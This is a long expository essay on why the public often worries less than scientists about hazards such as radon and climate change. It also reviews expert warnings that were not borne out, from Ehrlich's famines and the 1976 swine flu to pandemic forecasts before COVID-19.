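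The best-known experiment is by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a university campus $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, and saw her picture gave $2.83 on average, while those who read that food shortages affected millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia gave $1.17. In a later experiment the averages were $2.38 and $1.14, and people who received both the girl's story and the statistics gave $1.43.

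Small and colleagues concluded that a single child arouses sympathy, while figures make people calculate, which weakens that sympathy. Teaching people about this difference also lowered gifts to Rokia, the single child, to $1.36 and barely changed gifts to the millions. The researchers acknowledged that people might also have given little to the millions because $5 seems useless against a famine.

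The effect has not held up well. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and receiving help. When Maier and colleagues later corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation almost vanished. They also ran their own version of the Rokia study, which FORRT's replication database lists as a failure in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, ran two experiments with 3,671 people and real donations. When people knew what their choice would do for the child, seeing the child's name, age and photograph did not make them more generous.

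The lack of a named victim is therefore a weak explanation for calm about radon or the climate. It is also indirect, because the experiments measured gifts to strangers, not fear of a hazard. There is firmer evidence that people give more when they believe their gift will be useful. Lake (2026) reports in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* that a review led by René Bekkers of VU Amsterdam found that donors reliably give more when their money is likely to push a campaign over its target.

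### Learning from experience and from figures

People judge a rare danger differently depending on whether they have read its probability or lived with it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues showed this in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, using 100 Israeli students and small sums of money. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read this description, 64 percent took the certain loss.

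Other students saw only two unlabelled buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to see what each paid before making one choice for real money. Only 28 percent of them took the certain loss. Students typically pressed each button about seven times, and the chance of missing a 10 percent event in seven tries is:

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

Nearly half of those who sample the gamble seven times will therefore never see the bad outcome. More sampling helps less than one might expect. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, the bad outcome should come up twice per person on average, but 392 will see it once or never, and only 323 more than twice. By the same arithmetic, someone who lives for 30 years in a house with a 1 percent yearly chance of flooding has a 74 percent chance of never being flooded.

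Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that people underweighted rare events because of small samples, not psychology, since many of the students had never seen the rare event. Barron and Ursino argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that the effect goes beyond sampling error. In 2018 Dirk Wulff and colleagues analysed more than 70,000 choices from such experiments. They found that small samples were the largest cause, but some of the effect remained when researchers had almost eliminated sampling error. The underweighting of rare events is much better established than the identified-victim effect.

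The psychologist Elke Weber, one of Hertwig's co-authors, argued in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) that few people had yet suffered noticeable harm from warming, so their experience gave them no reason for alarm. Recent events also influence people more than old ones, so people usually give rare disasters too little weight, but too much just after one happens. Climate scientists are different because some observe the Arctic directly and nearly all are used to trusting statistics.

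This explains why the weather outside did not frighten people, but most of them learned about global warming from the news. News reports are descriptions, and in laboratory studies descriptions make people give rare events more weight. Weber mentions parents who refuse a vaccine after reading that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. She argues that climate warnings are too abstract and statistical to produce a strong emotional reaction. The theory therefore needs something like dread to explain why one description frightens people and another doesn't. Weber's later paper, *What shapes perceptions of climate change?* (2010), adds that people who don't trust scientists have difficulty learning from their descriptions.

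### Other people's harm and later harm

People tend to think bad things are more likely to happen to others. New Jersey homeowners thought this about radon, and Bostrom reports the same optimism about many risks. In the late 2000s, the Association for Psychological Science noted that most Americans did not think they personally needed to worry about global warming, even if they believed in it.

Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed in 2011 that much of the evidence for this optimism is weaker than it looks. If about 1 house in 15 has high radon, the other 14 owners will be correct if they say their risk is below average. A survey would therefore find most people calling themselves safer than average even if none of them were biased. The owners in New Jersey still had no test results to support their optimism, but a survey average can't prove that people are deceiving themselves. When it comes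 to the wider environment, people seem more optimistic about where they live than about the future. In a 2009 study of 18 countries, Robert Gifford and colleagues found that people in most of them thought their local environment was better than environments elsewhere, but expected conditions to get worse over the next 25 years.

People may expect that harm and still give it little weight because it is far off. Economists usually reduce the weight of a future loss by a constant percentage for each year of delay. People's actual choices often fit a hyperbolic formula better:

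Constant rate: present weight = loss ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Hyperbolic: present weight = loss ÷ (1 + k × t)

Here t is the delay in years, and r and k measure impatience. Suppose k is 0.25. Delaying a $1,000 loss from today until next year cuts its weight by a fifth, to $800, while delaying it from year five to year six cuts it by only a tenth, from $444 to $400. A $1,000 loss 50 years away counts as $74, compared with $228 at a constant discount rate of 3 percent. Cutting emissions looks like a bad deal on these terms because the costs come early, when they count most.

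Weber admits that hyperbolic discounting mostly restates the behaviour without explaining it. In experiments, Dutt and Gonzalez found that people took more climate risks when the harm came later, though the timing made no difference to people who learned about the harm through experience. But David Hardisty and Weber found in 2009 that people discounted future losses less steeply than future gains, and discounted changes in air quality much as they did money. These results give no sign that people discount environmental harm especially steeply. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that most people in opinion polls already think climate change is happening now and nearby, and that attempts to make it feel closer have had mixed effects on willingness to act.

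### Getting used to the heat

Gradual change can also escape notice because people's idea of normal changes with it. In 2019 Frances Moore and colleagues examined more than 2 billion Twitter posts from the United States to see when people remarked on the weather. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season, but less once those temperatures had recurred for several years. They seemed to compare the weather with what they remembered from roughly two to eight years earlier. If people's idea of normal keeps shifting this quickly, the warming that climate models project for this century would hardly ever seem remarkable to them.

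Even after people stopped mentioning these temperatures, their posts in general were still as negative in such weather as before. The researchers took this as a sign that people had stopped finding the heat worth discussing, not that they had adapted to it.

This is good evidence about salience, but it comes from only one platform and a few years, and it doesn't show what the same people believed. A person can stop remarking on hot Octobers and still think the planet is warming. Americans also grew more concerned in the 2010s as the weather became warmer, so habituation did not keep people from becoming more worried for other reasons.

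### The finite pool of worry

Several researchers have suggested that people can worry only so much, so concern about one danger reduces concern about another. Weber warned that alarming people about the climate could therefore make them neglect other risks. The early evidence included a study of Argentine farmers, who worried less about politics as they worried more about the climate. The idea became a popular explanation for the fall in climate concern during the recession after 2007, but too much else changed in those years to test it.

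COVID-19 gave researchers a better opportunity, because it frightened people everywhere within weeks and had no obvious effect on the evidence about climate change. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated it as a bigger threat than the virus.

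Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh reached the opposite conclusion using Twitter posts. Between 2019 and 2021, people posted less about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, and their posts contained less fear and anger. But posts mainly measure what people are thinking and talking about. In 2023, Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, used surveys and social media to measure attention separately from worry. Attention moved from the climate to the pandemic, but people who worried more about COVID-19 did not worry less about the climate, and often worried more.

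People therefore seem to have limited attention for hazards but not a limited capacity for worry, at least over a couple of years. The loss of attention may still matter for policy. When Timmons and colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary government budget among hazards, how often they thought about a hazard predicted their choices better than how severe they thought its effects were. It was also the best predictor of whether they reported taking precautions themselves.

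### The ozone hole and the greenhouse

Sheldon Ungar, a Canadian sociologist, thought that the speed of a threat mattered less than whether people could picture it. In articles published in 1998 and 2000, he compared the ozone hole with global warming. Both came from invisible gases that build up over decades, but only ozone loss caught the public's imagination. Ungar argued that science fiction and video games had already made people familiar with the idea of deadly rays coming through a hole in a shield. Because the rays caused skin cancer, people could also easily connect the threat to a day at the beach. Global warming had no equivalent picture, and the word "greenhouse" suggests a pleasant place.

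In polls from 1989 and 1990, more Americans were alarmed about ozone loss than about climate change, which supports his claim that concern differed. Speed doesn't easily explain the difference, because scientists had expected ozone loss to be slow too. The ozone hole did appear quickly, but it was over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives.

Comparing two cases can't show that the picture made the difference, because ozone had other advantages, including cheap alternatives to spray cans and, by 1990, a treaty. Many American shoppers had turned away from spray cans ten years before anyone had heard of an ozone hole, although people were already describing ozone as a protective shield. Radon is also simple to explain, and the EPA's television spot gave it a frightening image, but the spot had little effect.

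More people may also have known the image of the ozone hole than understood it. In interviews published in 1991, the anthropologist Willett Kempton found that Americans often thought the ozone hole caused global warming. This is wrong, but it is a natural mistake if one imagines the hole letting in extra sunlight. People who made it could think that giving up spray cans would cool the planet.

### Low concern as a reasonable response

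All these explanations assume that people should worry more than they do, but someone with a sick parent or an insecure job may agree with climate scientists about the facts and still rank climate change below many other problems. That person's worry would also change almost nothing, since one household's emissions have no noticeable effect. Moderate concern does not clearly conflict with expert opinion either, since many of the American scientists surveyed in 2007 expected only moderate danger.

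*Engaging with Comparative Risk Appraisals* (Rocks, Schubert and colleagues, 2017) offers some support for this view. The study gave 2,065 people in England short descriptions of 12 environmental risks. When people judged the risks one at a time, their answers differed from those of government experts, but when they could see all 12 together, they ranked them in a similar order. Air pollution, a very scattered harm, ranked highest for its effects on society and on the environment. The comparison with experts was rough, and the public still thought the loss of wildlife less likely than the experts did. Even so, part of the usual disagreement may come from asking about hazards in isolation.

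Respondents also held themselves less responsible than government, industry or scientists for managing each of the 12 risks. These groups can do more than individuals about foot and mouth disease or polluted rivers, but feeling less responsible can also become a reason not to think about a problem. The sociologist Kari Norgaard spent the winter of 2000–01 in a Norwegian town where the snow came unusually late. People there accepted that global warming was happening but avoided discussing it because it made them feel helpless and guilty. Their silence would look like indifference in a measure of salience, although many were troubled.

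Calm can also be reasonable from the point of view of someone who distrusts scientists. A person who thinks that scientists exaggerate has little reason to worry more after another warning. In a 2009 study of American surveys, Ariel Malka and colleagues found that greater knowledge about global warming went with greater concern among people who trusted scientists, but not among those who distrusted them. Whether the distrust is itself reasonable depends partly on how earlier warnings turned out.

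This defence is hardest to make for radon, because the danger is personal, a test is cheap, and repairs reduce the risk to the household that pays for them. A person who has never smoked might sensibly decide not to bother, but that decision is harder to defend for a smoker, whose risk from the same radon is many times higher. Some people were also alarmed enough to plan a test but did not order one, so their inaction was not a considered choice. In the Ohio experiment, people who already planned to test were far more likely to order a kit after receiving practical instructions and an order form than after seeing only a warning.

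## Scientists' warnings that were not borne out, from 1968 to 2009

Since the 1960s, experts have warned of mass famine, a deadly influenza, a winter caused by nuclear war and an epidemic of fatal brain disease. None of these has happened on the scale they described, and people who distrust scientists' warnings can cite them as examples.

A false alarm is a warning of serious harm that did not occur and would not have occurred even without preventive action. The warnings in this section do not necessarily all fit that definition. Some rested on a mistaken idea of how the harm would come about. In other cases, officials or journalists presented a worst case as a forecast, people may have prevented the harm by acting, or the question is still open.

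### Ehrlich's famines

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever emergency programmes governments started. The world's population was growing by about 2 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years, and he did not believe harvests could keep up. India had just had two failed monsoons and depended on American grain, and he doubted that the country would ever feed itself.

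William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a diplomat, had voiced his fear the year before in *Famine 1975!*. But high-yielding wheat and rice were already spreading rapidly in Asia, as Lester Brown of the US Department of Agriculture described in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1968. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, and world population growth began to slow. Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s in countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia.

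The success of the new crops counts against Ehrlich's forecast, because he had written that the famines would come despite any such effort. His defenders can argue that fear of famine encouraged the work on those crops, but India was already importing the new seed in 1966, two years before *The Population Bomb* was published. It is also unclear whether the public was calmer than the experts, since the book sold about two million copies and made Ehrlich a regular guest on American television.

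### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey. Most of the sick had that winter's ordinary strain, but by mid-February laboratories had found a different virus in five soldiers, one of whom had died. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. In *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006) count 13 soldiers who went into hospital or died, and estimate from blood tests that the virus infected about 230. None of the patients interviewed had been near pigs, so the virus had spread from person to person. It disappeared from the base in February, and nobody isolated it anywhere else.

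Two theories made the outbreak look like the start of a pandemic. One was that pandemics occurred roughly every 11 years, as they seemed to have done in 1946, 1957 and 1968. The other was that old strains returned in sequence, with the 1918 type next. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, described the 11-year cycle in the *New York Times* the same week the laboratories identified the virus.

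Walter Dowdle ran the laboratory at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) that identified it. He explains in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that the cycle depended on a misclassification. The strain of the late 1940s was a variant of the virus already circulating, so the true gaps between pandemics since 1890 were 28, 39 and 11 years.

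The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March 1976. Neustadt and Fineberg later interviewed many of those present for *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study commissioned by the next health secretary. Most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not discuss these figures at the meeting. Few expected the disease to be severe. On 13 March David Sencer, the CDC's director, completed a memorandum that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

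Mathews had merged two uncertainties, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each had a 2 percent chance, the chance of both was:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

Even if each event had a 20 percent chance, the chance of both was only 1 in 25. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) blame one of Mathews's staff for bringing up the comparison with 1918 and write that the CDC had deliberately underemphasised it. But the second item in Sencer's own list of "facts" was that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918–19.

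On 24 March a group of scientists meeting with President Ford voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and he asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. Russell Alexander, a CDC adviser, had asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it, but Sencer did not pursue the question. His staff thought storage would fail because a vaccine takes about two weeks to give protection and air travellers could spread influenza faster than that. Kilbourne defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

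Evidence against a pandemic grew during the spring. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. European experts mostly preferred to wait. In April and May a panel of 15 American scientists put the chance of further outbreaks at 10 percent, and thought an epidemic would be more like the ones in 1957 and 1968 than the one in 1918.

A 10 percent chance was still enough to justify making a vaccine. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion, so a one-in-ten chance of another like it meant an expected loss of 3,300 lives and $390 million. A $135 million programme would have paid for itself if it prevented about a third of that financial loss. Whether to inject the vaccine before the virus reappeared was a separate question. Sencer's budget set aside $100 million of its $134 million for buying vaccine, so storing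 it until then would have saved little money, but it would have spared healthy people the side effects.

Vaccination began on 1 October, after manufacturers had refused to release any vaccine until the government accepted liability for injuries. A Gallup poll that summer had found that almost all Americans knew of the programme but only about half planned to take part. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, after vaccinating about 45 million people in ten weeks, more than in any earlier influenza season.

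*Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the excess at about one case of Guillain–Barré per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all. In a pandemic, the vaccine would probably have saved many more people than it harmed. Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (European Environment Agency, 2013) reports that the federal government also faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation.

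Neustadt and Fineberg rejected the popular view that Ford had acted for party advantage. They thought the specialists had too much confidence in theories based on little evidence, saw a chance to advance causes they already supported, and were too eager to make politicians do the right thing. Officials had committed themselves to more decisions than necessary, made no plans for changing course, and asked too few questions about the science or the practical difficulties. They had also given little thought to the press or to their agencies' long-term credibility.

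The most damaging criticism seems to be that officials decided too much at once. Manufacturing could not wait, because egg suppliers would soon slaughter the roosters needed to produce fertile eggs for the vaccine. But no similar deadline forced a decision in March to inject more than 200 million people. Sencer and Millar agree that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate, but they maintain that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

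### Nuclear winter

The warning about nuclear winter has never been fully tested, because that would require a nuclear war. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations in *Science* of how smoke from burning cities would block sunlight. They found that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C after a war of several thousand megatons. Even 100 megatons exploded over cities might bring months of frost in summer. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, so it left out the heat that winds carry from the oceans to the land.

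A National Research Council committee concluded a year later that severe effects were a clear possibility but the uncertainties were very large. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much less cooling. They judged the most apocalyptic outcomes extremely unlikely, though they still expected serious damage to farming. Sagan's standing suffered again in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt harvests in South Asia. The smoke stayed low in the atmosphere, and its effects were mostly regional.

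Later models supported part of the original warning. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that a large war would cool the world by 7 to 8°C on average and that much of the cooling would last for years, because sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it above the rain. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated in 2018 that fires in a regional war would send far less soot that high. The first estimates of summer cold were too severe for many places, but researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise and how high.

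### Variant CJD and the figure of 136,000

In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disorder, probably from eating meat from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). Millions of people had eaten such meat in the 1980s. Nobody knew how many of them were infected or how long the disease took to appear.

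Scientists could not answer either question from the early deaths. About 70 people had died by the middle of 2000. If the incubation period was short, they might be half of an eventual 140 deaths. If it was very long, they might be one in a thousand of an eventual 70,000. That August, Azra Ghani and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the deaths so far were consistent with anything from 63 to 136,000 cases among people with the genetic type then known to be susceptible. The highest totals required average incubation periods of 60 years or more.

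News reports naturally featured the top of the range, often as "up to 136,000", which was accurate but easy to mistake for an estimate. The researchers had not said that the middle of the range was likely, and they had good reason to publish the full range, since the data could not rule out the highest figure. Each further year without a surge made long incubation periods less plausible. By 2003 the same group's best estimate was about 40 more deaths. Britain has recorded 178 deaths in all.

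In an opinion piece on Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of precautionary regulation, contrasts these relatively few deaths with credible projections of far more. But the projections already accounted for bans on infected meat and feed, which had reduced people's exposure from the late 1980s, so the small total doesn't show that the bans were needless. A 2013 study of stored appendixes also suggested that about 1 in 2,000 Britons carried the abnormal protein. Most carriers may never fall ill, but Hansen and Tickner had some reason to list BSE and variant CJD as unsettled.

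### The 2009 influenza pandemic

A new influenza virus that spread from Mexico in the spring of 2009 did cause a pandemic, but a milder one than governments had prepared for. In July British officials published a planning figure of up to 65,000 deaths. It assumed that 30 percent of a population of about 61 million would fall ill and that 0.35 percent of them would die:

61,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.0035 ≈ 64,000

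Both percentages were at the top of their ranges, so the result was a worst case for hospitals to plan around. Many headlines presented it as a forecast. Officials lowered the worst case to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October, and the final count was 457.

Critics also accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of declaring a pandemic too readily. According to Inside Story, the Canadian doctors Richard Schabas and Neil Rau argued that WHO had dropped severe disease from its definition of a pandemic just before the virus appeared. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that public health planners defined a pandemic by how far a new virus spread. Many people, however, thought the word described how deadly the virus was. Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 programme, chaired a review that found no evidence of misconduct at WHO but found its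 definitions confusing.

A 2012 study led by CDC researchers estimated that the 2009 influenza pandemic killed about 280,000 people worldwide in its first year, which is near the lower end of the annual toll from ordinary influenza. But about four fifths of them were under 65, while ordinary influenza kills mainly older people. Vaccination explains little of why the toll fell short of the worst case, because most countries received their vaccine too late.

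### When action may have prevented the harm

The table gives the main reason why each warning was not borne out.

| Warning | Main reason | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Famine, 1968 | Wrong mechanism: food supply grew faster than population | Fear of famine may have encouraged work on crops |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Wrong mechanism: pandemics follow no regular cycle | Mathews also reported a worst case as a forecast |
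| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Question still open | The first model overstated some of the cooling |
| Variant CJD, 2000 | Worst case reported as a forecast | Food controls reduced exposure, and silent infections may remain |
| Pandemic influenza, 2009 | Worst case reported as a forecast | The pandemic itself was real |

Action did not clearly prevent harm in any of these cases. The best-known case where it may have is the Year 2000 computer problem. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. Some experts expected failures in banking, power and transport. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

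The Australian economist John Quiggin has argued that much of the spending was wasteful. Italy, Russia and many small businesses did far less to prepare than the United States or Britain, but they also had few serious failures. If repairs had prevented a disaster, those who made fewer of them should have suffered one. The comparison is imperfect, because the countries that prepared less also tended to depend less on computers and used some software that American companies had already corrected.

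Engineers could test part of the Year 2000 warning by setting a computer's clock forward. Many programs failed, so the fault was real. But the tests could not show whether scattered failures would have combined into a national breakdown or whether staff would have fixed them within days. It was probably worthwhile to repair the most important systems but not to check every small office. Nobody can say how much harm the repairs prevented. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the European Environment Agency looked for needless precautions to include in a 2001 report and found no case strong enough, though it named the Year 2000 problem as one to examine later.

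Ozone depletion is a clearer case of prevented harm, because scientists measured the chlorine destroying ozone over Antarctica and then saw chlorine levels fall after countries restricted the chemicals that released it.

### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner examined how often governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as overreactions, most of them from a few books critical of regulation. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if authorities had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk was absent. For that evidence, they looked first to reviews by international bodies, then to reviews by national bodies, and then to individual studies. The counts below come from their full list.

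| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone depletion, global warming, radon |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones, BSE and variant CJD |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

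In 1977 the US government required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't seem to apply to people. Food irradiation kills bacteria, but American regulators gave it no new approvals for many years after animal studies raised doubts about its safety. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to do more damage than it did. Hansen and Tickner concluded that such false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

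Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) replied to an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox objected that Hansen and colleagues had called risks real without evidence of actual or potential harm. He said they had sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or statistical associations as proven causes. A review using such criteria could count even a nonexistent risk as real, and would then find few false positives however many there were.

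The standard of proof also favours Hansen and Tickner's conclusion. It is very hard to show that something is harmless, and they note that the WHO's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Some of the cases they left open may yet turn out to be false positives. A 2024 review commissioned by WHO, for instance, found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

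The Scientific Alliance pointed out that the review's definition counts a scare as a false positive only if it led to government regulation. The definition therefore excludes the MMR vaccine scare, which led many British parents to refuse a safe vaccine. This definition suits a study of regulation, but it makes the total a poor measure of how often warnings are wrong.

The share of false positives depends heavily on which cases one counts. The 4 false positives are under 5 percent of all 88 cases. Counting only the real risks and the false positives gives 4 out of 32, or 12.5 percent. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms to the false positives gives 15 out of 43, or 35 percent, but this is too high because some of those alarms were justified. For example, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused serious infections. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases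 differently.

### Which warnings people remember

These percentages do not measure how often warnings in general turn out to be false, because the 88 cases were ones that critics had attacked. The list omits warnings that everyone accepts and minor scares that nobody criticised.

Well-known cases of scientists being more alarmed than the public have a different bias. Ozone depletion, climate change and radon are famous largely because the hazard proved real. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings that the public ignores, and 30 are correct. If historians later write about 20 of the correct warnings and only 2 of the others, 91 percent of the remembered warnings will be correct, compared with 30 percent of all those issued. Spectacular failures such as Ehrlich's are also remembered, but quieter warnings that come to nothing usually leave little record.

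A fairer test would use a list made before the outcomes were known. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur, describes a test close to this. Mazur took 31 public warnings about the health risks of technology, made between 1948 and 1971, from a list another researcher published in 1977, and checked them against later evidence. He judged 18 valid and 13 (42 percent) mistaken. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than those from government agents or campaign groups. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was right.

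Even this list includes only warnings that became public controversies, and many of those probably alarmed the public at least as much as the experts. To find out how often scientists are right when they are more worried than the public, someone would have to record such disagreements as they arise and follow all of them, including those soon forgotten.

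## Pandemic warnings before and after COVID-19

In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of 15 political leaders, agency heads and experts, warned in *A World at Risk* that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and that the world was not prepared for one. By December, people in Wuhan, China, were falling ill with a new coronavirus. WHO later estimated that 14.9 million more people than normal died worldwide in 2020 and 2021.

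COVID-19 was partly a case of experts seeing a danger that everyone else ignored. But most specialists had expected influenza, and in the first weeks of 2020 senior health officials told the public not to worry.

### Bird flu and SARS

In 1997 H5N1, an influenza virus that normally infects birds, infected 18 people in Hong Kong and killed six. The authorities slaughtered the city's poultry and the outbreak stopped, but the virus returned in 2003. *Avian Flu Survey* (Blendon, Benson and colleagues, 2006) reported 169 confirmed human cases and 91 deaths in seven countries by mid-February 2006. The true fatality rate was probably lower than these figures suggest, since people with mild infections rarely got tested.

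SARS, a disease caused by a then-new coronavirus, spread from China to about 30 countries in 2003 and killed 774 of roughly 8,100 known patients. Health workers ended the outbreak within months by isolating the sick, which worked because people with SARS seldom infected others before they were clearly ill. The outbreak was a good warning about coronaviruses, but it was misleading about how easily doctors could contain them, because people with COVID-19 often spread it before they have symptoms.

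The best-known warnings came in 2005 from Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who directs CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, summarised in CIDRAP's *Osterholm says world isn't ready for flu pandemic* (2005), he wrote that in a pandemic the world would be severely short of vaccines and medical supplies and the global economy could come to a standstill. He calculated that 1.7 million Americans and 180 to 360 million people worldwide would die if a new virus killed the same share of people as the 1918 influenza. He made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* that summer. In the same issue, Garrett's *The Next Pandemic?* (2005) said that H5N1 had "all the earmarks" of the disease scientists had long forecast.

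Osterholm was right about the shortages and the economic damage. COVID-19 has killed more than a million Americans, which is not far from his figure, but the worldwide toll was much lower than he feared. H5N1 still does not spread easily between people.

In November 2005, researchers surveyed 19 medical experts at a conference on avian influenza. Carnegie Mellon's *U.S. Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic* (2006) reports that their median estimate was a 15 percent chance that H5N1 would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. If it did, they expected 20 million deaths worldwide in the best case and 180 million in the worst. Even the best case implies an expected loss of 3 million lives (0.15 × 20 million). Seventeen experts from other fields put the chance at 60 percent. H5N1 had not begun to spread efficiently between people by late 2008, which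 is much stronger evidence against the 60 percent estimate than against the 15 percent one.

### Why specialists judged the risk high

New pandemics usually begin when a virus passes from animals to people, who have little or no immunity to it. This happens often, but most of these viruses spread no further. A virus's spread depends on its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The number of deaths depends on how far it spreads and on its fatality rate, the share of infected people who die.

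Suppose 100 people catch a virus from animals. If each infects 0.5 others on average and half of those infected die, the outbreak ends after about 200 infections and 100 deaths. If each infects 2 others and only 1 percent die, the tenth round of new infections alone comes to:

100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 infections, and about 1,000 deaths

With five days between rounds, that takes about seven weeks, and the numbers are still doubling. H5N1 has behaved like the first virus and COVID-19 more like the second. Specialists feared a mutation that would let H5N1 spread easily while it remained unusually deadly.

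They also pointed to past pandemics. In CIDRAP's *A severe pandemic is not overdue*, Peter Sandman, who had studied public reactions to radon, listed nine influenza pandemics since 1700. The gaps between them followed no pattern and ranged from 3 to 56 years. Nine in about 300 years is 3 percent a year, or roughly a one-in-four chance in any decade. But nine events are too few for a precise estimate, and if pandemics occur at random, the average could be from about 1.4 to 5.7 per century.

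The estimate for severe pandemics is even less certain, because only the one in 1918 was clearly catastrophic. Sandman therefore thought it was fair to say "not if, but when" about the next influenza pandemic but not about a severe one, and he warned that listeners would confuse the two. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, invited that confusion at the launch of the 2019 report by saying that the next influenza pandemic was "a matter of when, not whether" and, a few sentences later, that a pandemic could kill up to 80 million people (WHO, *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch*, 2019).

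### The report and exercises of 2019

The board also based its estimate of 50 to 80 million deaths on the 1918 pandemic. That pandemic killed up to 2.8 percent of the world's population, equivalent to more than 200 million people in 2019. The board's range evidently allows for some improvement since then. The range proved too high for COVID-19, but the board's economic estimate was, if anything, too low. The World Bank had calculated that a pandemic like that of 1918 would cost up to 4.8 percent of global output. In 2020 the world economy shrank by about 3 percent, when forecasters had expected it to grow by about 3 percent. COVID-19 was less deadly than the pandemic in the scenario but did more economic damage, partly because governments closed businesses and people stayed at home to avoid infection.

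A month before the board reported, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, tourists returning from China spread a new strain of H7N9, another bird influenza, and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists what went wrong. HHS was supposed to lead the response but could not direct other departments or pay them. The country could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccine, and foreign suppliers could not have made up the shortage. States closed schools at different times, which confused people.

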